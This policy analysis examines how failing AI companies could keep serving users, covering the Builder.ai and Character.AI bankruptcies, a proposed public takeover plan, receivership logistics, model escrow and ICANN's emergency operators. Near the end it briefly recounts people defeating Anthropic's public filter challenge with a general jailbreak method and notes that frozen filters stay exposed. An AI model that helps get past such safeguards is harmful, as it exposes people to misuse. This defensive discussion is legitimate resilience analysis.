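
### Builder.ai: too late for the stay

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, sold custom apps to businesses and promised to build them largely with AI. It announced in May 2025 that it would enter insolvency proceedings. According to press reports at the time, a lender had taken $37 million from its accounts, leaving it about $5 million. Its American arm filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy within weeks.

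The automatic stay could not undo the lender's withdrawal, because it begins only when a company files for bankruptcy. By then Builder.ai had no money to operate. Customers who had paid for unfinished apps became creditors, and those whose finished apps ran on hosting arranged by Builder.ai had to recover their code and data and find a new host. The company reportedly owed Amazon and Microsoft more than $100 million for cloud services.

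Much of Builder.ai's product was ordinary programming by human engineers, and the company did not develop frontier models, but the same order of events could easily recur at a company that develops them. Lenders commonly have the right to take a borrower's cash when it breaks its loan terms, and they have a strong incentive to do so before the insolvency stay begins. To protect users, an authority would have to act before the lender does, or require the company to hold money that lenders could not reach.

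### Character.AI: a sale that kept the service on

Character Technologies, the owner of Character.AI, where users talk to invented personalities, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs. No hospital depended on Character.AI, but it is a useful test because it ran its own models for millions of users.

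Character.ai had been looking for a buyer for more than a year. According to a court declaration by its investment banker, summarised in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026), an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The prospective buyers liked the product but feared the lawsuits and regulators accusing its chatbots of harming children.

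Disney then agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, but did not want the app. It paid $7.5 million of this before the filing. Rijo judged that the app would probably close unless someone came forward by mid-December with a plan to run it. The deadline for closing Disney's deal was 17 December, 66 days after the filing and 22 days fewer than the example hospital would have needed.

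After an auction on 1 December, Character.ai chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to take over its app, brand and AI models for more than $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. The company expects to close both sales around 31 December and says users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption. A reserve bidder is in place in case the first deal falls through.

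Ordinary bankruptcy can keep an AI service running for the 80 days from filing to transfer, even at a company that almost nobody had wanted to buy. But this took some luck, since the buyer was formed only the day before Character.AI named it as an opening bidder. Many investors could also raise $24.7 million in a few weeks, but not enough to buy a frontier developer or pay its computing bills.

#### The fight over chats

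In mid-October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring Character.ai and its users' data. The company's standard sale contract included none of them, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The states also objected to the auction rules, partly because Disney would keep a $700,000 fee, legal protections and the staff it had hired even if another bidder won. Eight of them called Disney's bid "nothing more than a veiled attempt to buy releases", according to Rijo's *Disney keeps Character.ai's ex-CEO and staff even if outbid, 8 states say* (2026).

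At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections of the states and the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog. *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the revised rules at least dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November, then for $10 million, showed how far a buyer's wishes can differ from users'. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract required a court order letting chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". The order also had to free the buyer from liability for users' past conversations with the chatbots. Character.AI's promises in the contract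 about consent and age checks would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that.

Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed Character.AI's bankruptcy sale, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The data included chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026). By then the case also had a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, whose appointment is listed among the court filings in Jones's *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (2026).

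The deal announced after the auction excludes all under-18s' accounts and their data. The company does not give a reason, but the change came after the objection and was likely a response to it. Adults' chats still go to the buyer. The exclusion depends on the company knowing who is under 18, and some children will have lied about their age.

The harder problem Jones raises is that removing a child's chats from the files does not remove whatever a model learned from them. Character.AI trains its models on users' conversations, and the models are part of the sale. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data as well. That would satisfy the privacy objection but could leave the buyer with no service to continue.

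*Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in late November the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind the bidder, and that the backer was the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. As of 5 December the judge had not approved the sale itself. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

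For a companion app, continuity and privacy are hard to separate, since a user who loses years of chats has lost much of the service. But a hospital's discharge summaries are in its own record system, so a new owner could take over the model without receiving any old prompts. A living will for a critical AI service could therefore rule out the sale of users' logs with little disruption to users.

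### A government takeover in place of bankruptcy

New Consensus, a progressive American think tank, sets out the most explicit plan for applying bank resolution to AI in its policy paper *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*. It assumes that AI investment is a bubble and that the government will be tempted to bail out AI companies when it bursts. It proposes that the government instead take over the important companies that fail and turn them into public bodies.

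A Technology Stability Oversight Council would choose the companies in advance. It resembles the council of the same name in *Systemically Important Technology*, but with the Treasury in place of the Federal Reserve. The criteria are critical dependency in healthcare, energy, finance or government, a lack of substitutes, close integration with the financial system, and scale. New Consensus sets thresholds for banks, including assets of more than $250 billion, and says they leave banks no room to negotiate. For AI companies, it mentions market value, users and computing capacity but gives no numbers, so a developer would have plenty of room to negotiate.

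New Consensus would require each designated company to prepare for conversion into a public utility instead of writing a living will. It argues that a living will plans for a company to shut down, when these services must keep running. Much of the preparation would be the same. The companies would keep technical documentation, place code in escrow with a third party, and write procedures for continuing their most important services.

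If a company failed, a new Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", would act as its receiver, with the power to seize the firm, remove its managers and run it as a bridge entity. In bank resolution, a bridge is a temporary company that takes over the operations worth keeping, while the shareholders and many of the creditors keep their claims on the old company. An AI bridge would need the model weights, customer contracts, key staff and enough computing power. The agency could also issue preservation orders forbidding the company from deleting weights or data, even if it had promised users it would. Such an order could be dangerous if the company was deleting a model because the model was unsafe.

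The FDIC normally sells a bridge bank or its assets, sometimes to a larger bank. New Consensus objects that selling to larger banks makes the industry more concentrated. It proposes instead that a failed AI lab become a nonprofit research institute loosely modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, with a board drawn from science, civil society, government and the workforce. The lab's models would be open to academic researchers under safety rules, and a trust with a legal duty to the users would hold their data. Failed data-centre operators would become a public computing utility.

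#### What the government would pay

The price would exclude anything the authors regard as hype. Their definitions amount to:

P = TA + IP − L

Here P is the purchase price, TA is what tangible assets such as chips and buildings would sell for today, IP is the value of patents and software that have already earned revenue, and L is the company's debts. Goodwill counts as zero, and the government may not use market value or forecasts of income.

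A hypothetical lab has chips and buildings that would sell for $8 billion today, software with proven revenue worth $4 billion, and debts of $20 billion. Then P = 8 + 4 − 20 = −$8 billion. The shareholders get nothing, and the creditors are owed $8 billion more than the assets are worth.

The formula does not define an important number, the value of a model that serves paying customers. Such a model would presumably count as proven software, but its value comes from the income it will earn, and the paper rules out income-based valuation. A newly trained model that the lab has not yet released would count for nothing, although it might be the lab's most valuable asset.

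This is also in tension with another part of the plan, under which the government takes on the company's senior debt, the debt that is repaid first. If $15 billion of the lab's debt is senior, the government would take on all of that for assets it values at $12 billion. The extra $3 billion would go to lenders from the fund that New Consensus wants to finance with industry levies. That looks rather like the kind of rescue the paper sets out to prevent, unless the agency can write the senior debt down.

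### Ramzanali's public cloud

Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also thinks a crash is possible and also opposes a bailout. The paper, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, sets out an agenda for Congress to have ready before a crash. It distinguishes a burst bubble confined to technology, like the dot-com crash, from an economy-wide crash like the one in 2008. In the milder case, the first companies to fail would include "neoclouds", which rent out spare computing capacity and depend on a few large customers.

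Under Ramzanali's proposal, Congress would turn data centres stranded by a crash into a public cloud and keep funding AI research that companies might abandon. If the government did give a company financial relief, Ramzanali would want the public to get something in return, such as shares in the company.

Unlike a takeover of a provider, this proposal starts with buildings and chips. A public cloud could give a receiver somewhere to run a failed company's model, but it would probably come too late for the hospital, because a data centre becomes a stranded asset only after its tenant has stopped paying, and Congress would then have to set up the cloud. The proposal makes most sense as a way to save useful equipment, with some other arrangement to cover the first three months.

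### Who would trigger a takeover, and when

Under New Consensus' plan, the government steps in when it determines that a company is "failing or likely to fail". This test works fairly well for banks, which must hold a set amount of capital, so a supervisor can see when one is approaching the minimum. AI developers have no such requirement. In early 2026 OpenAI expected to spend more cash than it took in until 2030, according to reporting cited by Ramzanali. By some measures, a company in that position is failing throughout those years, even though it remains solvent as long as investors are willing to fund it.

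Dodd-Frank makes it deliberately hard to seize a financial group. In most cases two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary must then agree after consulting the President. If the company objects, a federal court has 24 hours to review the decision. New Consensus does not say who would decide whether to seize an AI company, or how the company could challenge that decision.

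The agency could do harm by acting too late or too early. If it waited for a missed payment, a lender might already have emptied the accounts, as happened at Builder.ai. If it acted early, it might destroy a company that investors would have saved. Even a rumour that officials were discussing a company could frighten off its lenders, especially once the lenders had worked out what they would receive under the formula.

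A more objective trigger would be a minimum amount of cash, set high enough to run the critical functions until users had moved. Falling below it could start a period of closer supervision rather than an immediate seizure. Officials would not have to judge whether a business model will work in 2030.

An AI provider's takeover would also be harder to hide from users than a bank's. New Consensus describes a bank conversion that begins on Friday evening and ends when the branches open on Monday, but hospitals use their software all weekend. The FDIC has resolved more than 500 banks since 2008, according to New Consensus, while FDIC-Tech would start with no such experience.

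### Whether the staff would stay

Before Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 66 of its 86 employees had left for Disney. *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Disney expected to spend about $180 million over three years on their pay and retention, an average of over $900,000 a year each. That is nine times the $20 million it agreed to pay the company. The money goes directly to the employees, so the creditors have no claim on it.

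A government receiver would face the same problem, because engineers could resign even if it froze the model weights. New Consensus would forbid mass layoffs at the converted institute, but that would not stop people from leaving. It would also allow competitive salaries, but cap them at "reasonable multiples" of the median worker's pay and replace stock options with bonuses tied to public benefit. Rivals could easily outbid that for the best researchers.

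Losing staff matters less for keeping a service running than for building new models. Character.AI's app stayed up after three-quarters of its staff had left, although an agreement with Disney on transition services may have helped. A receiver that only had to serve an existing model for three months might need a small fraction of the workforce. A living will could list those people and set aside payments they receive only if they stay, much as Disney did with a $30 million pool paid out on the first and second anniversaries of hiring.

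The case for converting the insolvent provider into a publicly owned research institute is weaker, because an institute working at the frontier would need to keep the provider's researchers. If most of them left, the public would own a model that was out of date within a year.

### Claims of expropriation

In discussing banks, New Consensus argues that its plan is not expropriation, because the shareholders of a failed company have already lost everything. That is right if the company is worth less than its debts. But the plan also covers companies that are only likely to fail, and it values them by a formula that ignores what a buyer would pay.

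In the example above, suppose a rival developer would pay $30 billion for the lab's assets. In an ordinary bankruptcy, the creditors would receive their $20 billion and the shareholders would share the remaining $10 billion, minus costs. Under the formula, the shareholders get nothing and the creditors may also face losses. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and courts usually measure that by market value, so the shareholders would have a strong case for compensation.

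The precedents suggest that investors would sue. New Consensus models its plan on the 2008 conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose shareholders were still suing over the terms in 2023, when a jury awarded them $612 million. Dodd-Frank reduces the risk of such claims by promising creditors at least what they would have received in a Chapter 7 liquidation. The AI plan could include the same minimum, but this would bring back the market values that New Consensus wants to exclude.

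### State control of a powerful model

A frontier developer in receivership would give the government one of the most capable models in the world and the power to decide who may use it, whereas a failed bank gives it a collection of loans. The plan would let the President use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry for national defence, to assign a failing company's technology to FDIC-Tech. The receiver's superiors might then be tempted to use the model for surveillance or military work that its developer had refused.

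The mixed board offers some protection, and New Consensus argues that an institute without shareholders would have less reason to release unsafe products. But the board would be in place only after conversion. The agency would have the most power and the least supervision during the bridge period, when it has just removed the managers and is working under time pressure. Congress could limit that power by allowing the bridge to serve only existing customers, for existing uses, until a fixed date. It could also forbid the agency from training new models or giving other parts of the government access they did not have before.

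Those limits would be easier to defend for a bridge that ends in a sale or closure than for one that ends in permanent public ownership. If the aim is to give users time to leave, the government does not need to own the model afterwards.

### The case for improving ordinary bankruptcy

New Consensus objects to leaving AI companies to the bankruptcy courts because a sale could send model weights abroad, put private data up for auction, cut off essential services and make the largest remaining companies even larger. In Character.AI's case, users' chats did go to auction, and the company tried to hide who was bidding. But the court forced it to disclose the bidders, the service kept running, and the winning bidder was not one of the big AI developers.

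Courts have other advantages. Lenders know roughly how bankruptcy will treat them, which keeps borrowing cheaper. Judges are independent of the government, which matters more when the asset is a powerful model. Bankruptcy courts also handle cases every day, whereas a dedicated AI agency might wait ten years for its first failure and then have to find expert staff at short notice. The FDIC is in a similar position with its authority over financial groups, which it has never used.

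Congress could also build on existing law, because the Bankruptcy Code already protects people other than creditors in some industries. In a railway bankruptcy, the judge and trustee must consider the public interest as well as that of creditors when deciding matters such as whether to close a line, and the government proposes the candidates for trustee. When a hospital or nursing home closes, the trustee must try to move its patients to a suitable alternative, and the cost of moving them ranks ahead of ordinary debts.

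Similar rules for AI companies would help a great deal. For designated critical functions, the law could require the judge to appoint a trustee who understands AI systems and to weigh the harm to users before allowing a service to stop. The cost of moving hospitals and banks to another provider would be paid before bondholders' claims. A counterpart to the privacy ombudsman could represent people who depend on the service. Buyers of weights could have to disclose their real owners and, as New Consensus proposes, any foreign purchase could automatically undergo a national security review.

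Timing is the main weakness. Courts cannot act until somebody files, and a board that hopes for one more round of investment may wait until the money is gone. Scholars at the Hoover Institution drafted a special bankruptcy chapter for large financial firms that would have let a regulator start the case. An AI version could give that power to the authority that designates critical functions and tie its use to the minimum cash requirement. The company could contest the petition before a judge, a better safeguard than the takeover plan offers.

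On the evidence so far, this is the better starting point. A government bridge might still be necessary for a developer too large for any buyer to take on, but it should be a last resort with an end date. Either approach needs cash from the first day. Ranking higher among creditors would not have helped Builder.ai's customers much, since only about $5 million was left to share.

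## Keeping a model running after its owner fails

Suppose a court puts a receiver in charge of a bankrupt AI developer that has enough cash for the 88 days the example hospital needs. The model is still answering requests, because the court order doesn't shut down the hardware. To keep it running, the receiver needs seven things, most of which other people can withdraw. The times in the table are rough estimates.

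| What the receiver needs | Who can withdraw it | How soon the service would suffer | What a plan could arrange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and decryption keys | Staff who control the keys | When machines next restart | A backup key with an outside custodian |
| Serving software | Engineers, by leaving | Days or weeks, at the first serious fault | Written procedures and a rehearsed restart |
| Chips and power | Host, chip lessor or electricity supplier | Seconds | Reserved capacity for critical functions |
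| Cloud contracts | Host | At the end of the notice period, or when bills go unpaid | Terms that continue under a receiver |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | Staff or outside suppliers | Hours or days | A smaller list of permitted users and uses |
| Engineers | The engineers and the rivals who hire them | Days or weeks | Retention pay for a named team |
| Licences for software, data and other firms' models | Licensors | When the licence ends | Advance consent to a temporary operator |

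### Weights, keys and serving software

Developers normally encrypt the weights they store. When a machine starts, it fetches the encrypted file, gets a key from a separate system and loads the decrypted weights into its chips. If the receiver loses the key, running machines will continue, but any that stop cannot start again.

Machines stop often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, mostly due to hardware, in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, with eight chips to a machine, a service that could not restart its machines would lose more than a quarter of them in 88 days. Serving a model may strain the chips less than training one, but software updates also require restarts. The custodian of a backup key should therefore test it regularly. The custodian should release the key only to a receiver.

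The serving software is harder to hand over because so much of it is specific to one company. Anthropic runs its models on four kinds of chip, made or designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built an "orchestration layer" that assigns work among them. The company told investors that the layer took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A receiver could use it to drop the most expensive host and move the work elsewhere, but only while someone on the staff understands it.

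In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse, although the weights had not changed. One fault sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's own engineers took weeks to find and repair all three. A receiver with a skeleton staff might not notice such a fault until doctors complained about their discharge summaries. A plan could include test questions with known good answers for the remaining staff to run every day.

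### Chips and the contracts behind them

A receiver would need only some of a developer's chips. Less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, according to an estimate in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of the rest paid for research and for training future models, which a receiver could stop on the first day. Critical functions would need only part of the computing used to serve customers.

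Keeping that part depends on contracts the developer wrote for other purposes. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX for about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports from the stock-market filing that either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. If SpaceX gave notice on the receiver's first morning, and the receiver told users the same day, the hospital would finish switching two days before the notice expired. SpaceX might need the bankruptcy court's permission to cancel, but it would have little commercial reason to keep the contract. It has told US regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers".

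*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic also buys short-term computing when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, including $5.0 billion worth in a single quarter. Anthropic's amended filing also lists $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that carry termination rights. Almost all of that is for later years, so a receiver with a three-month task should concentrate on the chips already running rather than those on order.

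An Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and covers the rent with up to $42 billion of notes, in effect IOUs, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period" (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), so the agreement seems to let the subsidiary keep issuing them through some kinds of trouble. But under US bankruptcy law, a bankrupt company cannot hold a lender to a promise of new credit, so a receiver should expect to pay the rent in cash. The subsidiary would also need to file for bankruptcy itself to be sure that the stay protects it from creditors. A bank's living will has to map its subsidiaries for much the same reason.

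Anthropic plans to depend less on the big cloud companies by leasing data centres that outside partners find, power and manage. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, according to Forlini. The leases would help if a cloud company wanted its chips for its own products, a danger Anthropic mentions to investors. But if Anthropic became insolvent, the receiver would have to keep more companies paid, and any one of them might be able to stop the service.

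The separate computing contract for critical functions would help here too. Under it, a host could agree to supply a receiver with a stated amount of capacity for 90 days, at a fixed price and with payment a week in advance. The host would take little credit risk, and the receiver would know the cost of the first three months.

### Engineers, filters and licences

Anthropic has a class of employee voting stock that holders lose if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. This may discourage some people from leaving while the company prospers. In a bankruptcy, the shares would probably be worthless and the votes would count for little, so the receiver would need cash to retain staff. Bankruptcy law restricts retention bonuses for executives but is much less strict about bonuses for the ordinary engineers who restart servers.

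Misuse filters also need people. A typical system combines smaller models that screen requests and replies, rules for suspending accounts, and staff who investigate what the filters flag. If a filter crashes, the serving software can either block every request or let every request through. Blocking requests stops the hospital's summaries, while letting them through removes a protection against, for example, someone seeking help with a weapon. A developer should choose between these options in advance for each type of customer, because a receiver who is a lawyer or an accountant will have no basis for deciding when a filter fails.

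Licences are the least predictable item. Baker Donelson, a law firm, warns that an AI company's licences for data, computing and other firms' models may be "impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance", and calls this area of bankruptcy law "largely uncharted". This matters most for application companies, which often depend on a model they do not own.

Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought in 2026, lost such a licence even though it was not insolvent. On 28 August OpenAI gave Cursor notice that it would stop supplying its models, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, and that it was giving the longest notice its contract provided. The notice was 76 days, 12 fewer than the hospital needs. A receiver could therefore find a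 good buyer for a failed medical-software company and still lose the service if the model's developer objected to the buyer. Vendors of critical applications should negotiate a notice period at least as long as their customers' switching time.

### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

Software customers have long used escrow to protect themselves against a supplier's failure. The customer, the supplier and an independent agent sign an agreement, and the supplier deposits its source code with the agent. The agent releases the code to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier becoming insolvent or failing to maintain the product. SCL's *Software Escrow* adds that the agent should check that the deposit is accurate, up to date and can be redeployed.

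Giving customers a copy of the software when its owner fails works tolerably well for a payroll program that they can install on their own servers. A hospital that received the weights of a frontier model would also need a cluster of specialised chips, the serving software, the filters and several engineers whom it could not afford. If three hundred hospitals each received a copy, the weights could also be stolen from any one of them.

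The agent should therefore release a frontier model to only one qualified operator. Besides the weights, the deposit should contain the exact version of the serving software, the program that turns text into tokens, the settings for each type of chip, the filters, the test questions and instructions for starting everything in the right order. The developer would have to update the deposit whenever it changed the model. To check that the deposit is complete, the operator should at least once start the service on empty machines, using only the deposit, and compare its answers with those of the live model.

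Some escrow companies already sell this idea. Codekeeper offers one service to protect the deposit and another to keep the live system running. It says it copies models, prompts and workflows every day and maintains a map of the hosting behind them. This is the vendor's own description, and it doesn't show that anyone could restart a frontier model this way. But the distinction between the two services is correct, and a law that only required developers to deposit their weights would not ensure that the live system kept running.

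### ICANN's emergency operators

Internet domains have a standby scheme that covers both the deposit and the live service. Every web address ending, such as .wed, has a registry, an organisation that keeps the master list of names under that ending. If the registry's computers stop, websites with that ending can become unreachable. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names, prepared for this when it allowed hundreds of new endings. According to its *Registry Operators*, ICANN temporarily activates an emergency operator if a registry is at risk of failing to sustain any of five critical functions.

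The registry answers lookups, which turn a domain name into a numerical address, and signs the answers cryptographically to prevent forgery. It also runs the system through which sellers register and change names, publishes a directory of registrations, and deposits its data with an approved escrow agent. *Registry Resilience Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity* describes these deposits as daily.

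Nominet's *Emergency Rescue* gives the limits on total downtime in a week as four hours for lookups, four hours for signatures and 24 hours for the registration system. Contract wording reproduced in Law Insider's *Emergency Thresholds* also makes missing escrow deposits a trigger, which is sensible because a registry in trouble may neglect its backups before its service fails.

ICANN signs contracts with replacement operators before a registry fails. Its *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* names three, from Canada, China and the UK, each with years of experience and a five-year agreement. Under the Canadian operator's contract (ICANN, 2019), once ICANN declares an emergency, the operator provides the five critical functions, continues the escrow deposits and, if ICANN directs, transfers the domain to a successor. New registries also had to provide a letter of credit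 or a cash deposit large enough to fund those functions for three years if the registry's agreement ended within its first five years.

ICANN has used the scheme only on a very small scale. The first case was .wed, whose owner went out of business in 2017, and it was still the only one when Domain Incite's *CIRA replaces CORE as emergency backup registry* appeared. In July 2024, the British operator, Nominet, took over .nowruz after its directory had been down for too long. It had "barely a dozen domains", according to Domain Incite's *ICANN takes over gTLD after Whois failures*. A week later, ICANN moved four more endings from the same owner into the scheme, none of which had outside customers. Murphy (2024) reports in *Four more gTLDs in emergency measures* that the owner had apparently not paid its technical supplier, which switched off the service. A cloud host could likewise switch off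 an AI developer's service if the developer stopped paying.

Several features would carry over to AI. An authority could name the functions in advance, measure them from outside, sign up operators before it needed them and treat a missed deposit as a warning. None of this requires officials to judge whether a company is "failing or likely to fail", the vague test in New Consensus' takeover plan.

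For AI, a long outage should probably trigger a takeover only if the provider has also missed a payment, lost its key staff or fallen below its minimum cash. In June 2025 a routine software update cut many of OpenAI's chips off from their network, and ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours. Under ICANN's four-hour limit, that outage would have been grounds for an emergency takeover of a solvent company that was already repairing the fault.

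Finding a standby operator for an AI model is a bigger obstacle. All domain registries use the same published protocols, and the data for a small one fits on an ordinary computer, so Nominet can run .wed much as it runs other domains. But each frontier developer has its own serving software, and most of the companies with enough suitable chips and experience are its rivals or suppliers. National security would limit the choice further. ICANN can give a Chinese organisation a standby role for the world's domains, but the US government would be very unlikely to let one hold an American developer's weights.

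### Carillion and the UK's outsourcing suppliers

Carillion, a British construction and services company, went into liquidation in January 2018 with about £29 million in cash and around 420 public-sector contracts. It cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons. The Official Receiver, a civil servant who handles insolvencies, took charge and used government money to keep those services going while the contracts moved to other suppliers. But construction stopped on two large hospitals, in Liverpool and near Birmingham, and they opened years late. A receiver for a failed AI provider might similarly have to keep the existing model in service and abandon the one in training.

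The government responded with new rules for its own purchasing. Its Outsourcing Playbook of February 2019 included "Resolution Plans (Living Wills)" for the "rare event of the supplier's corporate failure" (UK government, 2019). The document is now called *The Sourcing Playbook*, and resolution planning remains one of its eleven policies. The latest instruction to follow the playbook, *PPN 011 The Commercial Playbooks* (UK government, 2025), took effect in February 2025.

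The duty to give the government information for resolution planning applies to suppliers with critical service contracts and to those that depend heavily on public-sector work. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, they must provide this information at the start of the contract and keep it up to date. Under the government's model contract, the supplier provides a list of its public contracts and an explanation of its group structure, so that officials can see what its failure would affect and which parts of the group could operate separately. The supplier also provides a plan to continue the service after an insolvency.

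The Cabinet Office's *Resolution planning guidance note* (2021) also advises departments to consult centrally before they end a contract with a supplier that depends on public work, because one termination could push the supplier into insolvency and stop its services to other public bodies. AI customers could cause the same problem. If ten hospitals heard a rumour that their software vendor was failing and cancelled in the same week, they might cause it to fail and leave the remaining hospitals without a service.

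Governments could copy this approach quickly, since a department can write the duty into its next contract without a new law. But it would not reach far enough. A frontier developer earns most of its money from private customers, so it would not count as dependent on public work. A hospital's contract is usually with the software vendor, which may know little about the developer's finances or computing contracts. The department would have to require the vendor to get that information from the developer, and a small vendor has little power to insist.

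Carillion's services were also easier to keep going than an AI model would be. Its cleaners knew their hospitals and could immediately do the same work for a new employer. A receiver could hand over that work one hospital at a time, but cannot do this with an AI model because all its customers depend on the same central system and would lose it at once.

### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

For a few days in November 2023, Microsoft was ready to take over nearly everything from OpenAI. On Friday 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, resigned the same day. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models through its own cloud, but it learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public.

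By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights to carry on even if OpenAI disappeared. Late on Tuesday OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, with a largely new board.

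OpenAI was solvent throughout, and nobody had to test Nadella's assurance. But Microsoft had most of what the receiver in the table needs. It had a licence to the technology, copies of the models already running in its data centres, its own chips and filters, and a good chance of hiring the engineers. Businesses that bought OpenAI's models through Microsoft might have noticed little. Those with OpenAI accounts would have had to move to Microsoft to keep using the same models.

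The arrangement also gave Microsoft considerable influence. OpenAI's board could hardly resist pressure from its staff once they could move to Microsoft and work with the same technology. A standby successor makes the service safer but the developer more vulnerable, because a partner that can replace a company has less reason to help it survive. The limits suggested for a government bridge would also suit a private successor, which should be able to step in only at a receiver's request.

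### What Microsoft and other clouds could do now

Under terms that Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced in April, Microsoft keeps a licence, now non-exclusive, to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. Microsoft remains a major shareholder and OpenAI's primary cloud partner. New products will normally appear first on its cloud, but OpenAI can now serve all its products through any cloud provider.

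The previous terms, which OpenAI published in October 2025, are more specific about what a successor would need. Microsoft kept its rights to model weights, architecture, and the code for serving and adjusting models. Its rights to research methods, and to models meant only for internal use, were set to expire sooner. The April announcement omits these details. If they still apply, Microsoft could probably keep OpenAI's released models running but might have no claim to an unreleased one.

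Bankruptcy would not necessarily end such a licence. The protection for licensees, which does little for the hospital's software vendor, is valuable to a company that already has a copy of the weights. But it covers only the technology as it stood on the day of the filing, so the licensee cannot demand later improvements or repairs.

Other cloud providers' rights are less clear. Google's cloud runs some of OpenAI's services, and Amazon is the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). A distributor may only be allowed to sell access while the developer supplies and supports the model, without a licence to run the product by itself.

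The same question applies to Claude, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer to their own customers. The 33 exhibits to Anthropic's stock-market filing include financing agreements with Amazon and Google and a chip lease, but Rijo's list of them contains no contract for reselling Claude. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon might therefore have the machines, the customers and a working copy of the model, but outsiders cannot tell whether it could lawfully keep using the model to answer a hospital's requests.

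A standby licence would close this gap at fairly low cost. Anthropic and each cloud company could agree that, if Anthropic failed and a receiver asked, the cloud company would continue to serve existing customers for 90 days and pay Anthropic its usual share of revenue. Creditors would receive income from a model that might otherwise sit idle. Anthropic would still have to trust companies that, as Forlini points out, are its suppliers, competitors, investors and customers at the same time, and it might reasonably object to giving them more rights.

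### Why a frozen model gets worse

Whoever runs the model after its owner fails will probably have to leave it as it is, because the people who could improve it will have left or will cost too much. The model then becomes less useful and less safe as the conditions around it change, even though its weights do not degrade.

The software is the first thing to need repairs. In April 2025 the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, fixed a flaw that could let attackers run their own code on machines using one of its optional features. An operator without engineers might not install such a fix, or might break something else while installing it. Even without an attack, some of the security certificates that let a hospital's system recognise the service could easily expire during a three-month wind-down, because they now last at most 200 days. Renewing a certificate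 is a small job, but the operator needs someone who knows that the certificate exists.

Attackers also learn new ways to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a new set of filters, which had held up in thousands of hours of earlier testing. Within a week, four people had got past all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a general method that worked on every level. A developer with a security team can study a new method and retrain its filters, but a frozen service keeps using the old ones, and people can share a working method with anyone who still has access.

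Some functions also lose accuracy. Fraudsters change their tactics, so a model that screens card payments will miss more fraud each month unless the bank adjusts it. Clinical notes change more slowly, although a new drug or a revised guideline can still make a summary misleading. For most critical functions, this decline is probably tolerable for three months but not for two years.

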